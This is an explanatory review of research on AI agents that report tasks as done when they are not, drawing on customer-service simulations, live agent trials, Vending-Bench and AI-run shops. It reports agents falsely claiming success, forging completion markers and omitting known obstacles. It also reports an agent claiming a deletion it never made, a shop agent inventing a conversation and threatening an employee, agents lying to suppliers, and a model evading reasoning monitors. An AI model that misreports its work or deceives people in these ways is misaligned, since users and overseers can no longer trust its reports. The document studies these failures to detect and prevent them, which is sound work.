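*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked for the same mistake in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agents ran on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each conversation, a program checked whether the company's database was in the state the task required. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent claimed success in its closing message, for instance by telling a passenger that a refund had gone to their card when no refund existed.

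| Type of company | Runs | Failures | Failures claimed as success | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

If every successful run in these figures ended with a claim of success, 8,146 of the 8,762 claims (93%) were true, compared with an overall success rate of 82%. On the same assumption, 88% of claims in airline and retail tasks were true, compared with a success rate of 78%. A company that closed every airline or retail ticket the agent claimed to have resolved would close about one in eight wrongly.

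The share of failures that models reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. According to Advani, its reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had. This result comes from one model on one set of tasks, so it doesn't show that reasoning makes false reports more common.

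Advani identified the claims by searching closing messages for phrases. "Successfully", "has been" or "all set" counted as a claim, while "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of failure. Advani classed a run as ambiguous if its message matched both lists or neither, which happened in 21% of failures. A human reader agreed with the labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200, though the sample excluded ambiguous runs.

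The phrases can't show what the agent did. If a customer asks to cancel one order and the agent cancels another, "Your order has been cancelled" is true of the action the agent took, but the database is wrong and the run counts as a false success. An agent that cancelled nothing and sent the same message would get the same label. The result may be equally bad for the customer, but only the second agent is wrong about whether its instruction took effect.

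### Why telecom might differ

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act and check the result. A customer whose phone still has no signal can say so before the agent finishes, which gives the agent feedback that the airline and retail tasks lack. This would explain the low rate, but Advani treats it only as a hypothesis because the data include only one such domain, with 15 false successes.

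Other differences could contribute. The phrase lists cover refunds, bookings and orders, so they may miss claims about a repaired phone connection. Ambiguous messages make up 18% of telecom failures, so even if all of them were false claims, the share would rise only to 21%. The true share could be higher only if some false claims were misclassified as admissions, for example because the agent also apologised. Telecom agents may also hand difficult cases to a human more often, which counts as an honest failure. A fair test would keep the tasks the same and change only whether the customer can check.

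### The coding agents

The same study includes agents that write code to carry out tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, so identifying a claim of success doesn't depend on how it is worded. Agents recorded a status in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of those (76%) they recorded "success".

That percentage depends heavily on which runs it includes. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they never recorded a status of failure. Including them would have raised the percentage, since all of their failed runs that had a status were false successes. The percentage also leaves out runs that stopped without recording a status. The two remaining designs had 1,042 such runs, and counting them as failures with no claim of success lowers the percentage from 76% to 49%.

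Someone reading the status needs to know how often "success" is wrong. The two designs recorded "success" 2,014 times, so about 71% of their success reports were false. The designs ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are much older than the models in the customer-service runs, so the 71% is weak evidence about current coding agents.

### False reports on a live system

The runs above took place on practice sites or in simulators. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents real email accounts, a chat server and command-line access, and had 20 researchers try to make the agents fail over two weeks.

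One researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After repeated requests, it asked for confirmation, reset its own email setup, and claimed that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The reset had removed only Ash's access to the account, so Ash could no longer check whether the message was still there.

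Another researcher demanded that Ash delete the names of people it had written about. Ash removed them from its memory files and said the record was gone, but the names remained in the text of the current conversation. It also announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding and then answered the next person who wrote. Ash had no way to mute incoming messages, so it was promising something it couldn't do.

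In both deletion cases, Ash had done something that could loosely be called deletion. A postcondition for a deletion is testable only if it names every place that must no longer hold the data. The paper stresses that these cases show that such failures can happen, not how often they do. The researchers were trying to provoke them, and these examples all come from one agent running on the model Kimi K2.5.

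### How well judges and classifiers detect false success

Researchers commonly look for false reports by having a second language model, called a *judge*, read the record of a run and estimate whether the agent succeeded. They often measure such a detector by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen false report of success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half.

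Suppose three false successes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three real ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The false success scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one false and one real success, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. A detector that gets less than 0.5 tends to rank real successes as more suspicious than false ones.

Advani tested five judges on about 100 false and 100 real successes from the customer-service runs. The judges read several versions of the record, four of which are shown here.

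| Judge | Full record | Without the closing message | Without any agent messages | Full record plus task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | not tested |

With so few runs, an AUROC near 0.6 is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so most differences within the table could be due to chance. But no judge exceeded 0.65 in any version, even when it received a specification that listed the expected actions.

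Advani attributes this to confident language. Three of the judges rated runs with phrases such as "successfully" as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. *The Verification Step Your Agent Pretended to Perform* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports second-hand that altering an agent's reasoning to look successful can raise judges' false-positive rate by 90%.

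Confident language can't be the whole explanation, though, because the judges didn't do much better without the agent's messages. They may be poor at comparing a long series of actions with what the customer needed, or they may have lacked some of the evidence. The study describes a text version of each run that cuts every tool result after 300 characters. If the judges read that version, they may have lacked important details.

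### Simple classifiers

Advani also trained simple classifiers, which do not reconstruct what happened. The simplest one counts words and pairs of words in a record, gives more weight to those that are rare across all records, and learns which tend to accompany false success. It reached an AUROC of 0.85 on tasks absent from its training data. A more complex method that combines many decision trees reached 0.83, as did a neural network with 184 million parameters.

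Part of this advantage may come from how the study chose its examples. A failed run counted as a false success only if its closing message contained a claim and no admission of failure, but the successful runs were not filtered this way. A classifier could therefore score well partly by learning the filter. Hiding the 30 most useful terms made almost no difference, and leaving out the closing message lowered the AUROC only from 0.932 to 0.924. But these checks seem to have used a random split of the data, so the classifier had trained on other runs of the same tasks and could have learned which tasks usually fail.

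The classifiers also depend on the vocabulary of their training data. When trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, they scored only about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised this to between 0.79 and 0.83, so a company would need someone to check a few hundred of its own runs before using such a classifier.

Advani assumes that staff can review 10% of runs. At that limit, the classifier catches 72% of false successes, and half of its alarms are correct. The best judge catches 13%, and 58% of its alarms are correct. But these figures imply that the two were tested on sets with different shares of false successes. That share equals the fraction of runs flagged, times the fraction of alarms that are correct, divided by the fraction of false successes caught, which gives about 7% for the classifier's runs and 45%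 for the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of them. The paper's claim that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes is therefore unreliable. The AUROC comparison doesn't have this problem, because AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes.

The coding-agent comparison is even weaker. The best judge scored only 0.54 and the decision-tree classifier 0.95, but the test contained no successful runs. It compared false successes with admitted failures, while the judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task. The right answer was always "no", and a judge that gave it with equal confidence for every run would score 0.5. The classifier's 0.95 measures how well it predicted from an agent's actions whether the agent would record "success" or "fail". A monitor doesn't need to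 predict this, because it can read the status directly.

### The limit of reading transcripts

Even a perfect reader of transcripts would miss some false successes. If a failed write returns the same "ok" as a successful one, the two transcripts look alike, and any judge or classifier has to give both the same score. If a share *u* of false successes are indistinguishable from real ones in this way, a detector can do no better than chance on those and at best perfectly on the rest:

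AUROC ≤ 1 − *u*/2.

If 40% of false successes leave no trace in the transcript, no model that reads only the transcript can score above 0.8, however capable it is. This limit probably doesn't explain the judges' low scores in the customer-service runs, where an agent typically took a wrong action or left out a necessary one. Either mistake would be visible in the transcript. The limit matters more for writes that fail without any signal.

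A classifier can also fail when the wording changes. Advani had a model turn 50 admitted failures into false successes by rewriting their closing messages as confident claims of success. The classifier rated only ten of them as more likely than not to be false successes. The paper counts those ten as cases where the rewriting changed the classifier's verdict, but a monitor using the classifier would have caught those ten and missed the other 40.

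### Honest errors and rewarded reports

An agent may report unfinished work as done because the information it received suggested the work was finished, or because similar reports earned rewards in training whether or not they were true. Developers train many agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which a score for each attempt makes the behaviour that earned it more or less likely. If a judge that reads only transcripts sets the score, an unfinished task with a convincing report can score well, and training then makes the agent more likely to write such reports.

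An accurate judge doesn't remove the problem if the scoring is careless. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for a true report of success, nothing for admitting failure, and loses *c* points for a false report of success. If the agent has a probability *p* of having finished, claiming success earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

Without a penalty for false claims, the expected score for claiming success is *p*, the probability that the agent succeeded, so claiming success is the better choice even when the agent is 99% sure that it failed. With a penalty of *c* = 1, claiming success is better only if *p* is above 0.5, and with *c* = 9, only if *p* is above 0.9. VIGIL's *B* score has no such penalty. It was designed for testing, but an agent trained on it would have no reason to admit failure.

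According to tianpan.co, the Reward Hacking Benchmark, a test of how agents exploit flaws in scoring, recorded agents "forging completion markers" and skipping required checks. Forging a marker is hard to explain as an honest error, because the agent takes an extra step to make the work look finished. This doesn't prove that training caused the behaviour, since the model might be imitating finished work in its training text.

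Developers also test for false reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, includes deception about coding work and behaviour with a broken search tool under deceptive interactions with users. OpenAI's summary for the later GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. The quoted sentence gives no rate. An agent that omits an obstacle it has already noted isn't reporting in good faith from incomplete information, even if every sentence in its report is true.

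Without such a note, the behaviour alone may not show why an agent reported falsely. In VIGIL, the agent had made no progress towards the goal in 65% to 88% of each model's false success reports. Chen and colleagues say the agent may have misjudged the scene or may use the report as a default way to end the episode, and that they can't tell which from their test. One way to find out would be to stop the agent just before it reports and ask whether the lamp is on, with nothing depending on the answer. If the agent answers "off" and then reports success, it hasn't misread the image.

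A different experiment would be needed to show that training causes the false reports. Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, scoring the first on how complete its transcript looks and the second on the true final state, with a penalty for the second copy's false claims. If the first copy made more false reports on new tasks but was just as accurate when asked separately about the state, the more likely cause would be that training had rewarded it for reporting completion. If both copies were equally wrong about the state, the cause would more likely be missing or misread information.

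A model's written reasoning can also provide evidence, for example if it mentions a failed step that the final report omits. But reasoning that never mentions an obstacle doesn't show that the model overlooked it. Thezvi also quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

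## Beliefs that were true once and have gone out of date

A report of finished work can be true when the agent makes it and false an hour later. Suppose an agent sets a customer's status to active and confirms the change by reading the record back. That afternoon, a colleague suspends the account over an unpaid bill. If the agent ships goods to the customer the next morning, it acts on an outdated belief, even though its log contains no failed calls or false claims.

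A belief that was never true needs a different check from one that the world has overtaken. A verifier that runs straight after the action catches the first, but it passes the second, because at that moment the belief is correct. Suppose an instruction works with probability *p*, and afterwards something undoes its effect at an average rate of *λ* per hour. The probability that the effect is still there after *t* hours is

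*p* e^(−*λt*).

With *p* = 0.95 and *λ* = 0.01, the probability that the effect is in place is 0.95 at first, 0.75 after a day and 0.18 after a week. If the agent checks immediately and finds the effect in place, the probability starts at 1 but still falls to 0.79 after a day.

### Writing over someone else's change

An agent can itself undo a colleague's work. Suppose a company keeps its prices in one file, and every save gives the file a new version number.

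1. At 10:00, an agent reads version 7, to which it has to add 30 products.
2. At 10:20, a colleague corrects the price of a printer and saves version 8.
3. At 10:45, after looking up the 30 products, the agent writes the whole file back. It writes its copy of version 7 plus the new products.

The printer has its old price again. Database engineers call this a *lost update*. Every reply the agent received was true, and the file even passes a test for the agent's postcondition because it contains all 30 products. A stricter postcondition would also have to cover the rest of the file, which the agent knows only from an old copy.

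The usual protection is a conditional write. The agent sends the new contents along with the version number it started from, and the server replaces the file only if that is still the current version. Here the server finds version 8 and rejects the write, so the agent learns that it failed and can add its products to the newer file. In the web's standard form of this, a server labels each version of a record with a tag, the client returns the tag with its write, and the server answers with error code 412 if the tag no longer matches.

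Only a conditional write, in which the server compares and writes in one indivisible step, removes the risk that a colleague saves the file between the check and the write. If the agent makes the comparison itself, it leaves a gap that programmers call *time of check to time of use*. If colleagues save the file twice an hour on average, the chance that one of them does so during the agent's 45 minutes of work is 78%. If the agent reads the file again just before writing and the model then takes 20 seconds to compose the write, the chance falls to about 1.1%. For a program that checks and writes within 50 milliseconds, it is about 3 in 100,000.

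When a write is refused, the agent has to redo some of its work. At the same rate of two saves an hour, only 22% of 45-minute attempts would avoid a conflict, so an agent that started from scratch each time would need between four and five attempts on average. It does better to keep the product details it has looked up and rebuild only the file. A version number also tracks changes only to its own item. If the agent sets a price using an exchange rate stored elsewhere, the price file may still be at version 7 after the rate has changed.

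### Old news in a new message

Reading a fact again helps only if the answer is current. Network researchers measure this with the *age of information*, which Kaul, Yates and Gruteser used in their conference paper *Real-time status: How often should one update?* (2012). The age at time *t* is

Δ(*t*) = *t* − *u*(*t*),

where *u*(*t*) is the time at which the source produced the newest information the agent holds. As *Taming Time-Varying Information Asymmetry in Fresh Status Acquisition* (2021) describes it, the age increases steadily and drops whenever an update arrives.

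Information ages from the moment its source produces it, so a message that arrived a second ago can contain old information. Suppose a warehouse copies its stock counts to a reporting server every hour on the hour, and copying takes ten minutes. An agent that queries the server at 14:05 gets an immediate reply with the 13:00 counts, because the 14:00 copy won't be ready until 14:10. If updates leave every *T* minutes and take *D* minutes to arrive, the age of the latest available counts varies between *D* and *D* + *T* and averages *D* + *T*/2. Here it ranges from 10 to 70 minutes and averages 40. Querying the server every minute would not make the counts any newer. The agent can't tell how old they are unless the reply includes the time of the count.

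More frequent updates can even make the information older if they have to queue. In the simplest model, updates leave the source at random times, and one link passes them on in order, taking a random time that averages 1/*μ*. If the link is busy for a share *ρ* of the time, the average age is

(1/*μ*)(1 + 1/*ρ* + *ρ*²/(1 − *ρ*)).

Suppose each update takes a minute to send on average. When the link is busy only 10% of the time, the receiver's latest information is 11 minutes old on average, because updates are rare. When the link is busy 90% of the time, the average age is still about 10 minutes, because each update waits behind earlier ones. The average age is lowest, about 3.5 minutes, when the link is busy roughly half the time. An agent that works through a crowded inbox from oldest to newest has the same problem with delay, so it should read the newest status messages first.

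### How often to check again

Suppose a fact changes at random at an average rate of *λ* per hour, a wrong belief about it costs *L* per hour, and each check costs *c*. The agent checks every *T* hours. The fact changes during an interval with a probability of about *λT*, and on average the change comes halfway through, so the agent is then wrong for *T*/2 hours. The total cost per hour is

*c*/*T* + *λLT*/2.

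The first part falls as *T* grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval:

*T* = √(2*c*/(*λL*)).

For example, a shop's agent displays a supplier's price, which changes once in 100 hours on average (*λ* = 0.01). A wrong price costs the shop $50 an hour, and a check costs $0.25. The best interval between checks is √(0.5/0.5), or one hour. The shop then pays 50 cents an hour, half for checks and half for errors. A rough estimate of *λ* is good enough. The interval depends on the square root of *λ*, so an estimate four times too high or too low would lead the shop to check every half hour or every two hours, which raises the cost by only a quarter, to 62.5 cents an hour.

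The derivation assumes that *λT* is small, so that a second change within one interval is unlikely. In the example it is 0.01. If the fact never returns to an earlier value, the exact condition is

1 − (1 + *λT*)e^(−*λT*) = *cλ*/*L*.

For a fact that changes once an hour, with *L* = $0.50 and the same 25-cent check, the simple formula still gives one hour, but the exact answer is about 1.7 hours. The exact condition has no solution if *c* is larger than *L*/*λ*, because a check gives the agent correct information for 1/*λ* hours on average and so can't be worth more than *L*/*λ*. If the supplier's price changed every second, a check would be worth at most 1.4 cents, and regular 25-cent checks would lose money. The agent should read the price only when it needs it in that case.

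Checks also help less when the replies are old. If each reply is *D* hours old when it arrives, the agent pays roughly another *λLD* per hour, however often it checks. In the example, a ten-minute delay adds about 8 cents per hour.

### Vending machines and late deliveries

Deliveries are a good test of whether an agent keeps track of changes that take time. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and orders goods from wholesalers by email. The goods reach its storage some days later, and the agent then gets an email saying they have arrived. It instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human worker or a robot, to move them into the machine.

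Each order confirmation gave an expected arrival date. When that date came, many agents assumed the goods had already arrived, although the delivery might come later in the day. The second agent then reported an error because the storage was empty. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but many agents treated it as a crisis. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. OpenAI's o3-mini made the same mistake in its worst run, and later spent about 1,300 messages writing tool calls in a form that had no effect.

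In those runs, the belief that the goods had arrived came too early, since it was false in the morning and might have been true by evening. Claude 3.5 Haiku's belief had gone out of date. It checked its inventory before the goods came, correctly found that they weren't there, and didn't check again. It then emailed the supplier every day, escalating its threats from 30 days' notice of legal action to one second's notice, and demanded a refund of $272.50 for products it already had. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a similar failure when it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock.

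Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one human participant, but its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. A full memory doesn't seem to explain the failures, because several models kept selling for weeks after their memory filled up. Backlund and Petersson describe the delivery mistake as the usual way runs went wrong, but they don't count how often it happened.

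Newer models do much better on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a simulated year and adds delayed deliveries and suppliers that go out of business. GPT-6 Astra averages a final balance of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 $11,182, and the leading models use their tools at a steady rate all year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $10,537 for Grok 4.7, compared with $35 for Grok 4.3. A misread delivery date therefore probably no longer ends the business for the best models.

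The balance doesn't show how often these agents still try to stock goods that haven't arrived and then recover. It also depends on bargaining, and Andon Labs caught all three of the new models lying to suppliers. The second version of the test also came with better tools for notes and reminders, so the gains are not all due to the models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

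Delays matter more in *AutoVend* (2026) because one agent supplies 20 machines from a shared warehouse, has to order ahead, and pays for each visit to a machine. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a program that followed fixed inventory rules. Poor demand forecasts could explain that result as easily as false beliefs about stock.

### Whether agents notice that time has passed

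A language model can't tell whether a reply came a minute ago or last week unless the surrounding program adds the time. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested what models do when given the time. They built 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already looked something up or carried out an action, and the user then asked a further question. In one type, the agent has booked a flight and the user later asks whether the booking went through. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long pause before the last question.

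For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from what it already had. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement. They scored each model by averaging how often it called a tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they didn't. A model that always calls a tool, or never does, scores 50%.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With timestamps on every message, none scored above 65%, even though the researchers had removed the cases on which people disagreed. Stating the length of the pause directly helped little, so calculating it from the timestamps was not the main difficulty. With timestamps, most models called tools more often in both kinds of case. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, as if they were using the number of messages to estimate how old the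 information was. The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases.

A general reminder to keep elapsed time in mind had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples clearly helped two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, but few of the others. Training on part of the data produced large gains, though Cheng and colleagues tried this only on small models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The score measures agreement with people's preferences, and nothing in these conversations changed during the pause.

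*ChronoState* (2026) instead tries giving the model the elapsed time as a separate number outside its text. For many facts, the surrounding program could handle outdated replies by itself. It can store the time of every reply, compare the reply's age with a re-check interval for that kind of fact, and mark the reply as expired or fetch a new one before the model sees it.

### How notes turn "sent" into "done"

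Agents that work for days can't keep every reply in view, so they or the program running them writes summaries. An instruction can change as it passes from one summary to the next.

| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| Email tool's reply, Monday | Message accepted for sending |
| Monday's summary | Emailed the supplier to order 60 cans |
| Tuesday's summary, after the supplier confirms | 60 cans coming on Friday |
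| Next Monday's summary | 60 cans in stock since Friday |

Nobody ever saw the cans, though each line is a natural way to shorten or update the one before. The summaries have dropped which stage the last acknowledgement confirmed, and when. An agent that reads only the last line has no reason to check, and it can't see that the claim came from the supplier's estimate. A note such as "ordered Monday, supplier expects Friday, arrival not checked" is barely longer and shows that the arrival still needs checking.

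Notes help only if the agent rereads them. In *Vending-Bench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day's business but never retrieved any of them.

### Removing a mistake from the record

Programs that shorten or repair an agent's record also have to decide what to do with the agent's mistakes. Removing a mistaken step from the record does not undo its effects in the world, though it may keep the model from reading the error and repeating it. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when the record does not match the world.

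In their first experiment, the agent fills a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right entry for each slot. The researchers took 319 tasks in which an agent had entered a wrong value, and saved the exact state. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from that state with four different versions of the record. The wrong value was still in the grid every time. The researchers looked at the next two or three slots that needed a correct value, usually including the wrong one, and scored the share that were right at the end.

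| Record given to the model | Slots correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Mistaken step rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no information about the task | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a true note that names the mistake and gives the right value | 65.8% |

The rewritten record and the true note both contain the right value, so a model that copied what it saw should have gained from either. Instead, rewriting the record lowered performance by 6.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 8.9). Part of the loss may have occurred because the model doesn't go back to a slot that the record shows as done. Nearly two thirds of the loss came from other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part.

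The gain from the true note is harder to interpret because the note came as a message from the user and made clear that work remained. Writing it also required knowing the right value. In a further test, a warning that named the wrong entry without correcting it had no clear effect. Also, 71% of the continuations used all 24 steps, so some of the differences may reflect work that the models had no steps left to finish.

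The second experiment used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and varied the actual outcome as well as the reported one. In 65 kinds of task, the researchers stopped an agent just after it had changed a database. They then varied separately whether the reply reported success or failure and whether the database contained the change. The table gives the share of the 1,040 continuations that completed the whole task.

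| Reply in the record | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.9% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

A false report of success lowered performance by about 17 points and a false report of failure by about 10, though the two ranges of uncertainty overlap. The models didn't rely only on the record. When it falsely reported success, they sent the request again in 53% of runs, compared with 10% when the change had really been made. False reports of failure led to duplicates, as they do with payments. In tasks where the step added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it a second time in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true report of success.

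Compared with a failure message, a success message helped six of eight models clearly more when the change was present than when it was missing, by the study's stricter statistical standard. Only five models did clearly worse with the success message when the change was missing and clearly better with it when the change was present. GPT-4o mini showed no clear difference. Part of the difference may come from the wording, because the failure message said outright that no data had changed, while the success message was whatever the app normally returned.

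Both experiments created the disagreement on purpose, and how often it arises in practice seems to vary widely. The agent declared the task done in 1,074 of the original grid runs. In 393 of those (37%), the grid held a wrong value that a reply had confirmed as set. The replies were right that the value had been stored, but the agent had chosen the wrong value. In AppWorld, all 72 successful writes in the original runs had taken effect.

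A program that rolls back the record and the world together avoids the problem, because the two still agree. If it can change only the record, it should leave the mistake visible until someone repairs the mistake's effect. After the repair, the record should show success, since models that received a true success message finished more tasks than those whose record still showed a failure.

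## When people, robots or other agents carry out the instruction

An agent that can't do a job itself may pass the instruction to a person, a robot or another agent. Suppose it asks a painter to repaint the back wall of a shop by Friday. The painter has to receive the message, understand which wall the agent means, agree to the job, start it and finish it. If the agent can't see the wall, it has to rely on the painter's reports, which can convey only what the painter believes. A painter who has painted the wrong wall by mistake will honestly report "done". If the painter writes at noon that the wall will be finished tonight, that is a plan, and an agent that records the wall as painted has recorded a false success.

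### Shops with an agent in charge and people at the shelves

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and asked Andon Labs' employees to restock or inspect the shop, so the same company did the restocking and the inspections. Under Claudius's instructions, physical labour cost an hourly fee but questions were free, so it could ask whether the shelves were full at no charge but had to pay to send someone to look. The published excerpt of the instructions includes no requirement for a photo, count or receipt as proof.

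The worst confusion that month began when Claudius invented a conversation about restocking plans with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. An agent that invents an acknowledgement may trust it over a correction from the people doing the work. For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. A customer who followed that instruction could truthfully report having paid, although the shop would have received nothing.

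Andon Labs later opened a full shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that an agent called Luna runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and a company card. Luna gives the staff tasks over the messaging service Slack and can ask them for photos of the shop, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg report. Luna can therefore see results in ways that Claudius could not.

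Luna, an AI agent that runs a store, wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. When one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports another case, from July, in which Luna logged "no issue" after an employee said they would be half an hour late, went silent, and opened the shop 91 minutes late.

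A warning is an instruction to arrive on time, and the next shift shows whether it worked. The failure here came in evaluating that result. Without the policy, Luna had no expected result to compare the arrivals with, much as the operators at Three Mile Island had procedures that seldom described the response they should expect. Leniency may also explain some of the failure. According to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, Luna approved every request for time off, including late ones that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. The press accounts don't establish whether Luna forgot the rule or noticed the lateness and forgave it, which would look much the same.

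SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna, the AI running the shop, got it ready for opening day but forgot to schedule staff. Nobody can report a failure to carry out an order that the agent never gave, so an agent that relies on complaints to detect problems will wrongly assume that the shop is fully staffed.

People correct orders that a software tool would simply carry out. Kaia Rivera, who works for an agent called Luna, said she has to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, where human baristas work for an agent called Mona, the agent ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of this and of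 a permit application that included Mona's sketch of a street it had never seen, which the police sent back for revision. Such objections are useful because the agent can learn from them why its instruction failed, but they take up other people's time. Willison considers it unethical to let such an agent send its uncorrected mistakes to police officers and suppliers, and wants a human operator to review actions that affect outsiders.

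### Proof from hired strangers

A regular employee will probably tell the agent that there is no stove, but a stranger hired for one task has less reason to, so the agent depends more on the proof it asks for.

*Towards a happy future with AI employers* describes how Bengt, another Andon Labs agent, hired a man to assemble a gym. Bengt found the worker online, instructed him by phone, watched the work through a camera, then paid him and left a review. The camera gave Bengt evidence independent of the worker's account. It could show that a weight rack was standing, though probably not whether every bolt was tight. Bengt didn't tell the worker that it was an AI or that it was watching, and Andon Labs lists both omissions as mistakes to correct. The worker said afterwards that he had recognised a bot on the phone and had no complaints.

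RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, offers such hiring as a service. Agents search profiles by skill, location and price, or post a task for people to apply to. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, its founder describes the idea as turning humans into "API's endpoints", meaning something a program can call like any other tool. Proof of completion then has to serve as the tool's reply, and accounts of it differ. heise online's *Rent a human* reports that, according to the site, people get paid once the agent is fully satisfied, on evidence such as photos. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes a "proof of presence", a verified photo or location reading that automatically releases payment from money held by a third party.

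Location readings and photos confirm different things about a task. A location reading can show that a worker stood in the post office, but not whether the worker collected the parcel or found the counter closed. Photos work better when taking the photo is nearly the whole job. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) lists tasks such as checking whether a shop's address exists and holding up a street sign for a picture. If the task is to clean a kitchen, a photo shows only what was in the frame at one moment. A worker can also fake the evidence, which is a separate problem from real evidence that doesn't show whether the task was done.

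So far, the more common problem seems to be that nobody does the work. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, reports that a $40 job to pick up a parcel drew 30 applicants but remained undone. An application confirms only that someone is willing, which is the earliest and weakest stage of acknowledgement. The site claimed more than 70,000 registered people at the time, but according to Landes, researchers found only 83 visible profiles. JURIST notes that by July the site claimed over 776,000 sign-ups, but an agent can't tell from a sign-up whether anyone will pick up the parcel. Workers can also have trouble finding paid jobs, and the reporter for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. Nobody has published a completion rate for the site, and humans write some of the requests themselves, so these cases can't show how reliably people carry out agents' instructions.

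### Confirming the order and confirming the work

Pilots and doctors use a *read-back* to catch misunderstood orders. The receiver repeats the instruction, and the sender compares it with what they meant. When an air traffic controller tells a crew to descend to 6,000 feet, the pilot repeats the altitude with the aircraft's call sign. If the pilot says "5,000", the controller corrects it before the aircraft reaches that altitude. On the radio, "roger" means that the pilot has received the message, and "wilco" means that the pilot will comply. To know that the aircraft has reached 6,000 feet, the controller still needs a later report or the altitude on the display.

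Read-back catches errors. In *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (Barenfanger and colleagues, 2004), hospital laboratory staff asked for a read-back when they phoned in results. This exposed 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%).

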